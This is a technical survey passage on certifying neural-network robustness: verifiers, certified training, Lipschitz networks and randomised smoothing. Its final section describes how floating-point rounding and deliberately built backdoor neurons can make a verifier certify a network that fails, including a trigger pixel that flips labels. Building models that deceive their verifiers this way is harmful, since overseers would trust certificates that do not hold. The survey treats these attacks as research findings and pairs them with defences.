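Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with MTL-IBP for a new benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN's results on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network that most papers in this area use. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified images, giving the most that any verifier could certify.

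| Dataset | ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
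| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Certified accuracy has risen much more since 2018 at radius 2/255 than at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained networks reached 50.02% and 32.04% at those radii, and the 2026 figures are 16 and 3.5 points higher, respectively.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using more than 800 hours. The timeouts matter most for the wide network at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is nearly six points below that of the ordinary CNN-7, but it has more than twice as many undecided images. If the wide network is robust on most of them, it is the more robust of the two, and a better verifier could reverse the ranking. Kaulen sees verification as a growing bottleneck for certified training.

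A long time limit matters less for comparing training methods. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 did not change their comparison of methods. At 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They would rather see researchers develop networks that are quick to verify than certify a few more images by running the verifier longer.

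### Comparing methods at more than one setting

Settings such as α, τ and κ trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so each method can produce a range of networks, but most papers report only one. This can make a comparison meaningless. For example, the original MTL-IBP paper reported 80.11% standard and 63.24% certified accuracy at 2/255, while a later benchmark study, CTBench, reported 78.82% and 64.41% for the same method. Neither result is better on both measures.

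Kaulen and colleagues instead compare Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front consists of the networks that no other network from that method beats on standard or certified accuracy without doing worse on the other. They searched for good settings automatically, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark, and ran complete verification only on the most promising networks. The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second. CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden neurons with intervals, then computes linear bounds on the margins in a backward pass.

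| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, published | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 66.84 / 52.85 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 52.59 / 35.09 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 55.11 / 33.77 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 55.29 / 34.49 |

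At 2/255, the newer methods are clearly better than the older ones. SABR generally gives the highest standard accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy, by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods contribute networks to the combined Pareto front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. The older methods had looked worse partly because later researchers dropped the gradual change in κ, which turned out to be important.

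The retuned results also qualify the paradox of certified training. CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds than plain intervals, beats plain interval training by more than four points in both standard and certified accuracy at radius 2/255. At 8/255, its standard accuracy is higher but its certified accuracy is lower. A tighter bound can therefore help if it is not too hard to optimise and the radius is small.

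The small differences in the table deserve little weight, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the test images. They call this practice clearly problematic but followed it because earlier papers do the same. Picking the best of 300 runs this way favours runs that did well by chance. When they chose settings on a separate validation set, the whole Pareto front at 2/255 was worse for every method, and almost all of it was worse at 8/255. They conclude that published results substantially overstate performance on new images. Part of the drop may come from having less training data, since the validation set took a fifth of the training images.

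### The cost in accuracy

Certified training lowers standard accuracy, sometimes drastically. De Palma's teachers and students have the same architecture, so they allow a fairly direct comparison on CIFAR-10. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images:

| ε | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
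| 2/255 | Certified, with teacher | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified, with teacher | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

Robustness itself probably accounts for part of the loss in accuracy, because a network that ignores small changes also has to ignore some useful detail. It probably doesn't account for the difference between the two kinds of training, because at 8/255 the PGD-trained network is 23 points more accurate and also withstands more attacks. Unless AutoAttack is missing a great many adversarial examples, most of the 23-point difference comes from training the other network so that its robustness can be proved.

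Loose bounds could explain that drawback, since they penalise networks that are already robust. Suppose inputs near x = 0 belong to one class and inputs near x = 3 to another, with ε = 1.4. The two-ReLU network labels every point in both balls correctly. Yet interval bounds allow a margin as low as −3 around x = 0, where it should be positive, and as high as 4.8 around x = 3, where it should be negative. Interval training would therefore change the network even though it is already robust. It could find a network that intervals can certify on both balls, such as m = 1 − 2·h2, but only by dropping the neuron h1. In an image classifier, the dropped neurons may be needed to classify other images.

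The results at 2/255 support this explanation. In Kaulen and colleagues' experiments, switching from pure interval training to SABR raised standard accuracy by over ten points and certified accuracy by over eight. If robustness alone caused the drop in accuracy, relaxing the interval loss should not have improved both measures. At 8/255, however, the same change added only about two points of standard accuracy and did not improve certified accuracy.

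De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this larger radius, because methods based on Lipschitz bounds do better there. Theory gives some support for this, since Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network has exact interval bounds even for |x|. But a certificate needs only a positive bound on the margin, not an exact one, so the theorem does not rule out accurate and certifiable ReLU networks at 8/255.

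Poor tuning explains some of the loss in standard accuracy reported in earlier papers. Retuning raised CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy at 8/255 by almost nine points without lowering its certified accuracy. But the most accurate 8/255 network in the 2026 benchmark, the wide CNN-7 at 57.74%, is 20 points behind De Palma's PGD-trained network.

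## Guarantees from output sets, Lipschitz bounds and random sampling

A constraint solver proves that a given network assigns the same label throughout a given ball, usually in the ℓ∞ norm. Other methods also give certified radii and certified accuracies, but many certify a specially built or randomised network, and most measure distance in the ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm. Their certified accuracies therefore need some conversion before they can be compared with those from constraint solvers.

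### Output sets

Output-set analysis computes, layer by layer, the set of outputs that the network can produce on the ball, or a somewhat larger set containing it. It then checks that every margin is positive throughout the computed set. Interval bounds are the simplest version and use a box as the set.

A zonotope keeps some of the dependence between neurons that a box loses. It consists of all points

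c + e1·g1 + e2·g2 + … + ek·gk, with every e between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g are the generators. An ℓ∞ ball is a zonotope with one generator per coordinate. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly: the analysis only has to apply the layer to the centre and the weights to each generator. An unstable ReLU bends the set, so the analysis encloses the ReLU's graph between two parallel lines of slope U/(U − L), where L and U bound the ReLU's input. The gap between the lines becomes a new generator.

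The example network has h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5), h2 = ReLU(x − 1) and m = 2·h1 − 10·h2 + 1. The ball of radius 1.2 around 0 is x = 1.2·e1, and the analysis gives

h1 = 0.602 + 0.85·e1 + 0.248·e2

h2 = 0.008 + 0.1·e1 + 0.092·e3

m = 2.121 + 0.7·e1 + 0.496·e2 − 0.917·e3.

The smallest possible margin is 2.121 − 0.7 − 0.496 − 0.917 ≈ 0.008, which proves robustness. Interval bounds gave −1. The difference comes from e1, which contributes 1.7 to the margin through h1 and −1 through h2, so most of its effect cancels.

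Linear bound propagation with parallel lines also gave 0.008, because it solves the same relaxation. Minimizing over the zonotope is a linear program in the e's whose only inequalities are −1 ≤ e ≤ 1. The minimum is the constant term minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so we can compute it without a solver.

A star set has the same form as a zonotope, but its coefficients can satisfy any list of linear inequalities. This allows an exact treatment of the ReLU. The analysis cuts the star in two and adds z ≤ 0 to one part and z ≥ 0 to the other. At ε = 1.4 in the example, h1 cuts the ball at x = −0.5, and h2 cuts the right-hand part again at x = 1:

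| Star | Margin | Range of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 ≤ x ≤ −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 2x + 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 1.4 | 12 − 8x | 0.8 to 4 |

The smallest margin is exactly 0.8. The stars are the network's linear regions within the ball, so exact star-set analysis is a form of case splitting. The number of stars can double at every unstable neuron. To avoid this growth, the analysis can keep a single star and add Ehlers' three triangle inequalities for each unstable ReLU. This gives the same lower bound on the margin as the triangle linear program, which is −0.29 here.

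Branch and bound can drop a case as soon as its bound is positive, whereas exact output-set analysis carries every star to the last layer. The extra work is worthwhile when someone needs the outputs themselves. If the network steers a vehicle, for example, its possible outputs at one moment help determine its possible inputs at the next. The final stars also show where the failures are: at ε = 1.6, adding m ≤ 0 to the last star leaves 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.6, the complete set of adversarial examples in the ball. Ladner and colleagues report that the set-based tools NNV, which uses star sets, and CORA, which uses zonotopes, came fifth and sixth in the 2026 competition.

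### Dividing the margin by the slope

A Lipschitz constant of the margin is a number L such that

|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

It follows that m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L·‖x′ − x‖, so m(x′) is positive whenever ‖x′ − x‖ < m(x)/L, and m(x)/L is a certified radius. Once L is known, certifying an input takes one run of the network and one division for each rival label. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives the time as milliseconds per input.

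Computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard (*LiST*, 2026), so the usual approach is to multiply the layers' constants. In the ℓ∞ norm, a linear layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and a ReLU's is 1. The example's layers have constants 1 and 2 + 10 = 12, so L = 12. At x = 0, where the margin is 2, the certified radius is 2/12 ≈ 0.17, while the true distance is 1.5.

Part of the loss comes from adding 2 and 10. The two ReLUs change the margin in opposite directions, so its steepest slope is 8, which would certify a radius of 0.25. The rest comes from using one slope everywhere. Within distance 1 of the input, the slope never exceeds 2, so a local constant certifies a radius of 2/2 = 1. But finding a local constant requires bounds that determine which ReLUs can switch inside the ball, and constraint encodings need the same bounds.

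Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of individual layers can give a very loose bound for a deep network. If each of ten layers can stretch some perturbation threefold, the product is 59,049, but the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. An ordinary network's output can also change sharply over a small distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. The margin of an ordinary residual network falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

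### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Most such networks use the ℓ2 norm, in which a matrix's Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. An orthogonal matrix preserves every vector's length, so its constant is 1, and a chain of orthogonal layers also has constant 1. If the vector of scores has constant L, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L, because the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector moves.

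Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep the weights orthogonal. Adding the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss makes each weight matrix W only approximately orthogonal, so the Lipschitz bound of 1 is no longer guaranteed. Another option is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and use exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights, which is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions this matrix is a rotation, and θ determines the angle. But training then has to compute the exponential and its gradient at every step.

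*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of that computation by updating the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, which a few terms of the exponential's series approximate accurately enough, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. The paper also proves that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. The network therefore replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Without the shifts, CIFAR-10 accuracy falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

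A Lipschitz bound certifies little if the margins are tiny, so the training loss has to encourage large ones. A common method subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct label's score before computing the cross-entropy, so the loss is low only if that score exceeds the others by more than this amount.

The table compares the best results that Hu and colleagues report with those of earlier networks. BRONet is from 2025. The training data for both CIFAR-10 networks, and for BRONet on ImageNet, also included images from a generative model.

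| Dataset | Network | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 0.14 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 0.42 | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
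| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's largest improvement is at radius 1 on ImageNet. At radius 0.14, it certifies only half a percentage point more than BRONet despite having 23 times as many parameters, though it was trained without generated images. More data also helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy.

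The Lipschitz approach does not yet extend well to transformers. Attention multiplies input-dependent values together, so its slope has no upper limit. Researchers have built variants with a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do not certify the original classifier f at all. They build a smoothed classifier g from it. The label g(x) is the one that f gives most often to x + δ, where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate the theorem: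 g gives the same label to every x′ with

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Since pB is at most 1 − pA, the radius is at least σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) whenever pA exceeds 1/2. With σ = 0.5 and pA of at least 0.99, it is 0.5 · 2.326 ≈ 1.16. The theorem assumes nothing about the architecture of f, so it applies equally to a transformer or to a program that nobody can inspect.

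The proof asks how far pA can fall when the input moves by a distance r, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs by r. The worst possible classifier puts its wrong labels where the shift raises the probability most, which is beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that classifier, the probability of the original label becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ),

and for any other it is at least as high. With the numbers above, the probability is still at least 0.91 after a shift of 0.5 and 0.63 after a shift of 1, and it can reach 1/2 only at 1.16. Brau and colleagues derive the same radius from a Lipschitz bound. The quantity Φ⁻¹(pA) cannot change faster than 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever f is, so smoothing also divides a margin by a slope.

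In the example network, f is wrong for x ≥ 1.5. With σ = 0.5, a noisy sample around x = 0 stays below 1.5 with probability Φ(3) ≈ 0.9987, so the certified radius is 0.5 · 3 = 1.5, exactly the distance from x = 0 to the nearest failure. The bound is tight because the failures lie beyond a single boundary, as in the worst case of the proof.

The guarantee covers g but not f. Suppose f also fails between x = 0.010 and x = 0.011. The noise lands there with probability 0.0008, so the certified radius shrinks only slightly, to 1.43, even though f now has an adversarial example at distance 0.01. Getting the guarantee requires deploying g, which means running f on many noisy copies of every input.

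Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Hedayatnia and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to choose the label and 10,000 fresh ones to count how often the network assigns it. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical formula, converts this count into a lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence. If the lower bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains. In the original example, about 14 of the 10,000 copies would land beyond 1.5, which gives a lower bound of about 0.997 and a radius of 1.37 instead of 1.5.

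The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ. Ten times as many samples raise this limit only to 3.8σ.

Hu and colleagues consider an error rate of up to 0.1% unacceptable where security is critical, and object that lowering it would take significantly more samples. The objection about sampling seems overstated, because when the votes are unanimous, doubling the samples reduces the permitted error from 0.1% to 0.0001% at the same radius.

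### Noise levels, accuracy and computing time

A larger noise level σ allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for both effects on CIFAR-10, using one pretrained model and 10,000 samples per image. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier classified 86.61% of images correctly but certified none at radius 1, which exceeds the limit of 3.2σ = 0.8. At σ = 1, it certified 19.34% at radius 1 but classified only 47.98% correctly.

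Sun and colleagues choose the noise level separately for each input. The certificate is valid only if the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified ball, so they use a second smoothed model to choose the level and certify that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and they split the permitted probability of error between the models. Certification took 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

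An ordinary classifier performs badly on very noisy images, so researchers either train it on noise or put a denoiser in front of it. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, make good denoisers. But they misjudge some of the noise, which leaves the classifier with unfamiliar images. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that causes the most damage after denoising and train the classifier on the results. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train a single network to denoise and classify in one pass. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at three ℓ2 radii:

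| Method | Samples per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 100,000 | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 10,000 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% |
| Lei and colleagues | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% |

The ranking is uncertain. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so sampling error alone is about nine points either way at radius 1. The base classifiers also differ. At radius 1, the three papers report 41.4%, 52.4% and 54% for the same earlier diffusion method without fine-tuning. Even so, every row is far above LipNeXt's 22.4% at that radius.

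The drawback of smoothing is its computing time. Cohen and colleagues report about 110 seconds per ImageNet image, from which Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Lei and colleagues' most accurate model takes 1 minute 41 seconds per image. A smaller one with 10,000 samples takes 6 seconds and certifies 45.2% of images at radius 1.

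### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ ball is very different from an ℓ2 ball of the same radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares ℓ∞ attacks with ℓ2 certificates of the same numerical radius in an experiment on network traffic, and cautions that the certificates do not cover all of those attacks.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 · 32 · 3 = 3,072 values. If each one changes by 2/255, the Euclidean length of the change is

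(2/255)·√3072 ≈ 0.43,

so an ℓ2 certificate has to reach that far to cover the whole ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.43 also contains changes of 110 brightness levels to a single value, which an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 does not cover.

With this conversion, smoothing is competitive for small ℓ∞ balls. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 62.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and therefore at least that share at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The best network in the 2026 competition's certified-training benchmark reached 66.04% at that ℓ∞ radius with a constraint-based verifier. LipNeXt's 55.8% is for an ℓ2 radius of 0.42, which is slightly too small to cover that ℓ∞ ball.

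At 8/255 the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. Sun and colleagues certify only 8.83% with smoothing at radius 1.75, compared with 35.49% for the competition's network at 8/255. The conversion factor grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so covering even 1/255 on a 224 × 224 colour photograph requires a radius of 1.52.

### Estimates without a proof

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) introduced CLEVER, which uses random samples to estimate the margin's Lipschitz constant L near an input. CLEVER computes the margin's gradient at many random points in a ball around the input and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes such maxima, and takes the distribution's upper end as L. The score is the margin divided by L, capped at the ball's radius.

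Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that an estimate of a lower bound may not be a valid lower bound, because random samples can miss the steep parts of a network. Suppose the example network first rounds x to the nearest 0.01. Its gradient is then zero at almost every point, so the estimated L is zero and the score equals the radius of the sampled ball. If the radius is 5, the score is 5, although there is still an adversarial example at about 1.5.

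Rounding makes the network discontinuous, which violates CLEVER's assumptions. Replacing each jump with a very steep ramp restores continuity but doesn't fix the problem, because random points almost never land on a ramp. Weng's team later proposed using a smooth substitute for the gradient of the rounding step. This helps when the evaluator knows about the step, but the score is still an estimate.

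A simpler test perturbs an input at random many times and counts the wrong labels. If none of 10,000 perturbed copies is mislabeled, the probability of a wrong label is below 0.07% with 99.9% confidence. This bound is useful when the perturbations in practice are random, as with sensor noise, but it does not rule out adversarial examples, because they can occupy a tiny fraction of the ball.

Random sampling can have almost no chance of finding a failure that a single gradient step finds immediately. Suppose the weighted sum of 784 pixels that illustrated the fast gradient sign method has weights of ±0.05 and represents a margin of 1.96. A worst-case change of 0.05 per pixel reduces this margin to zero. If each pixel instead changes at random by up to 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, limits the probability that the margin reaches zero to e⁻⁹⁸,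 or less than 10⁻⁴². No feasible number of random tests would find a failure at that probability.

Smoothing also starts from a small failure probability, but its guarantee applies to g, which labels an input by a vote of f's labels over noisy copies of that input. The noise distributions around two nearby inputs mostly overlap, so a small change to the input can't change the vote much. The guarantee doesn't cover the label that f gives to any single point.

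Conformal methods use held-out data to calibrate a guarantee that holds on average over inputs. Park and colleagues apply this to smoothing by training a surrogate network to predict pA in a single pass. On held-out images, they measure how far its predictions exceed the lower bounds from sampling. Subtracting a high quantile of these excesses from a new prediction gives a value that is below the true pA with a chosen probability. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and the method saves computation after about 100,000 queries.

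That probability applies to inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the held-out images, not to inputs an attacker chooses. The certified ball applies to the smoothed classifier, so the theorem does not guarantee the surrogate's answer if an attacker changes the image before the surrogate receives it.

Conformal prediction more commonly returns a set of labels that contains the correct one for, say, 90% of inputs. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, lowering the score threshold for including a label by L·ε preserves this guarantee under perturbations of size ε, since they cannot lower the correct label's score by more than L·ε. Smoothing can also preserve the guarantee, but it needs enough samples. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), a smoothing-based method using 64 samples per image returned all ten labels for every CIFAR-10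 test image.

The table compares the methods in their usual forms.

| Method | What it guarantees | For which model | Usual norm | Certainty | Computation per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete constraint solving, exact star sets | Same label on the ball, or a counterexample | The given network | ℓ∞ | Proof | Seconds to hours, with possible timeouts |
| Relaxations, zonotopes | Same label on the ball, or no verdict | The given network, preferably one trained for such proofs | ℓ∞ | Proof | From about two network runs to many linear programs |
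| Lipschitz bound | Same label within a radius | A network built with a small constant | ℓ2 | Proof | One network run |
| Randomised smoothing | Same label within a radius | The smoothed version of any classifier | ℓ2 | Typically 99.9% per input | 10,000 to 100,000 network runs |
| Robust conformal prediction | A label set that contains the correct label | A Lipschitz or smoothed model | ℓ2 | A chosen share of inputs, on average | One network run, or many with smoothing |
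| Random perturbation test | An upper bound on the probability of failure under random noise | Any classifier | Depends on the noise | A chosen confidence | One network run per sample |
| CLEVER | Nothing; it estimates a distance | Any network with informative gradients | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | None | Thousands of gradients |

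## What a certificate covers and how it can be wrong

A verifier reports that an input is robust when its solver reports that a set of constraints has no solution. This guarantees that the deployed network keeps its label throughout the ball around the input only if the constraints match the arithmetic the computer performs and the solver made no mistake. Even then, the system can fail on changes outside the ball. Researchers have found all three kinds of failure.

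### Rounding

Constraint encodings use real numbers, but computers run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give this example in 64-bit arithmetic:

10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 = 2020

10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ = 0.

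Near 10²⁰, the numbers in this format are 16,384 apart, so adding 2020 to 10²⁰ and rounding gives 10²⁰ again. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and software libraries add them in whatever order suits the hardware. Because rounding can make the sum depend on that order, the same network can give slightly different scores on two machines.

Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven decimal digits. The example network has h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5), h2 = ReLU(x − 1) and margin m = 2·h1 − 10·h2 + 1, and its failure nearest to x = 0 is at x = 1.5. At ε = 1.49999999 its smallest margin in exact arithmetic is 0.00000008, so it is robust. But 32-bit numbers near 1.5 are about 0.00000012 apart, so the computer stores the input 1.49999999 as 1.5, where the margin is zero.

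Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such gaps to attack Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier. They trained one network for MNIST at ε = 0.1 and one for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and took 32 images per dataset that the verifier had proved robust. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then used the verifier to find the point in the ball with the smallest margin. They changed that point at random by up to 0.0000002 per pixel, keeping every change that lowered the margin the network actually computed.

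They repeated this for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example inside a ball that the verifier had certified as free of them. This happened in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, and in 50 of the 256 cases that used the other four implementations.

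These images were deliberately placed at the edge of what the verifier can prove, so the success rate does not apply to ordinary test images, but it matters when an attacker can choose the input. A relaxation, such as the one CROWN uses, leaves some slack that can absorb rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. That protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one neuron's largest possible input is exactly zero, so CROWN concluded that the neuron never switches on. Rounding errors switched it on and changed the label in all five implementations.

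### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Someone who supplies the network can hide much larger failures. Zombori and colleagues built a neuron that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is larger than 2⁵³. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The three MILP solvers they tested behaved as if they had computed ω + 1 − ω, which rounds to 0, and treated the neuron as permanently off. All three gave the wrong verdict at all 8,500 settings.

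The team then used this neuron as a switch in an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained to be robust. If the top-left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image, exceeds 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. At ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier reported failures on 4.38% of test images, the same as for the original network, although the true figure is 100%.

A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to notice, but Zombori and colleagues could replace it with a product of ordinary-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 layers, and the attack still nearly always worked. Their defence randomly changes every weight by up to a billionth of its size. This leaves accuracy at 98.11%, but ω and −ω no longer cancel, and the difference between them is far larger than 1. About half the time the difference is negative and the backdoor is permanently disabled. Otherwise the backdoor still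 works, but the verifier can detect it, and in their test it found the failure on 98.3% of the images. They expect other numerical attacks to get around this defence.

Murray describes a later attack triggered by the computer instead of the image. The network changes its behaviour when it runs with a different order of summation or a different precision, so even a verifier that models one machine perfectly cannot detect a failure that occurs only on another.

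### Allowing for rounding in the proof

Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 does not protect against rounding error, because nothing limits the error to such a small allowance, especially in a network that an attacker designed. They suggest making every activation a multiple of s and every weight a multiple of t, so that every exact sum of products is a multiple of s·t. Rounding to the nearest multiple then recovers the exact result on any machine, as long as the accumulated error is less than half of s·t. Binarised networks are an extreme case of this design. The drawback is that a network has to be built this way from the start.

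For ordinary networks, the verifier has to bound the rounding error. FMIPVerify does this within a MILP by replacing exact values with intervals wide enough to include the error. According to Murray, its developers tested it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those in Murray's experiments.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. General software verifiers already model floating-point arithmetic, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 C programs with known answers. One program computes the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. On average, the verifiers were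 right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. None could reliably handle more than one layer of a network, although most have improved since an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023.

The most practical results so far are for Lipschitz certificates. Murray first showed that these need correcting too, by testing a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. On ordinary networks, a search for counterexamples refuted certificates only at radii of about a millionth or less, and no certified test image failed at the standard radius. Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16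 apart, so the small differences between scores get lost. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but 24 of those had a nearby image that the network labeled differently. When Murray made the same change to a CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The computed function therefore has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the exact network's constant L and separately bounds how far the computed scores can differ from the exact ones anywhere in the ball. The margin must exceed L·ε plus an allowance for that difference. For a network certified before deployment, measurements from a 64-bit run reduce the allowance.

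The table shows the certified accuracy that remains, with those measurements, for four of the five image networks Murray tested. GPUPoly is a GPU version of DeepPoly that also accounts for rounding.

| Dataset | Lipschitz, exact arithmetic | Lipschitz, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
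| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

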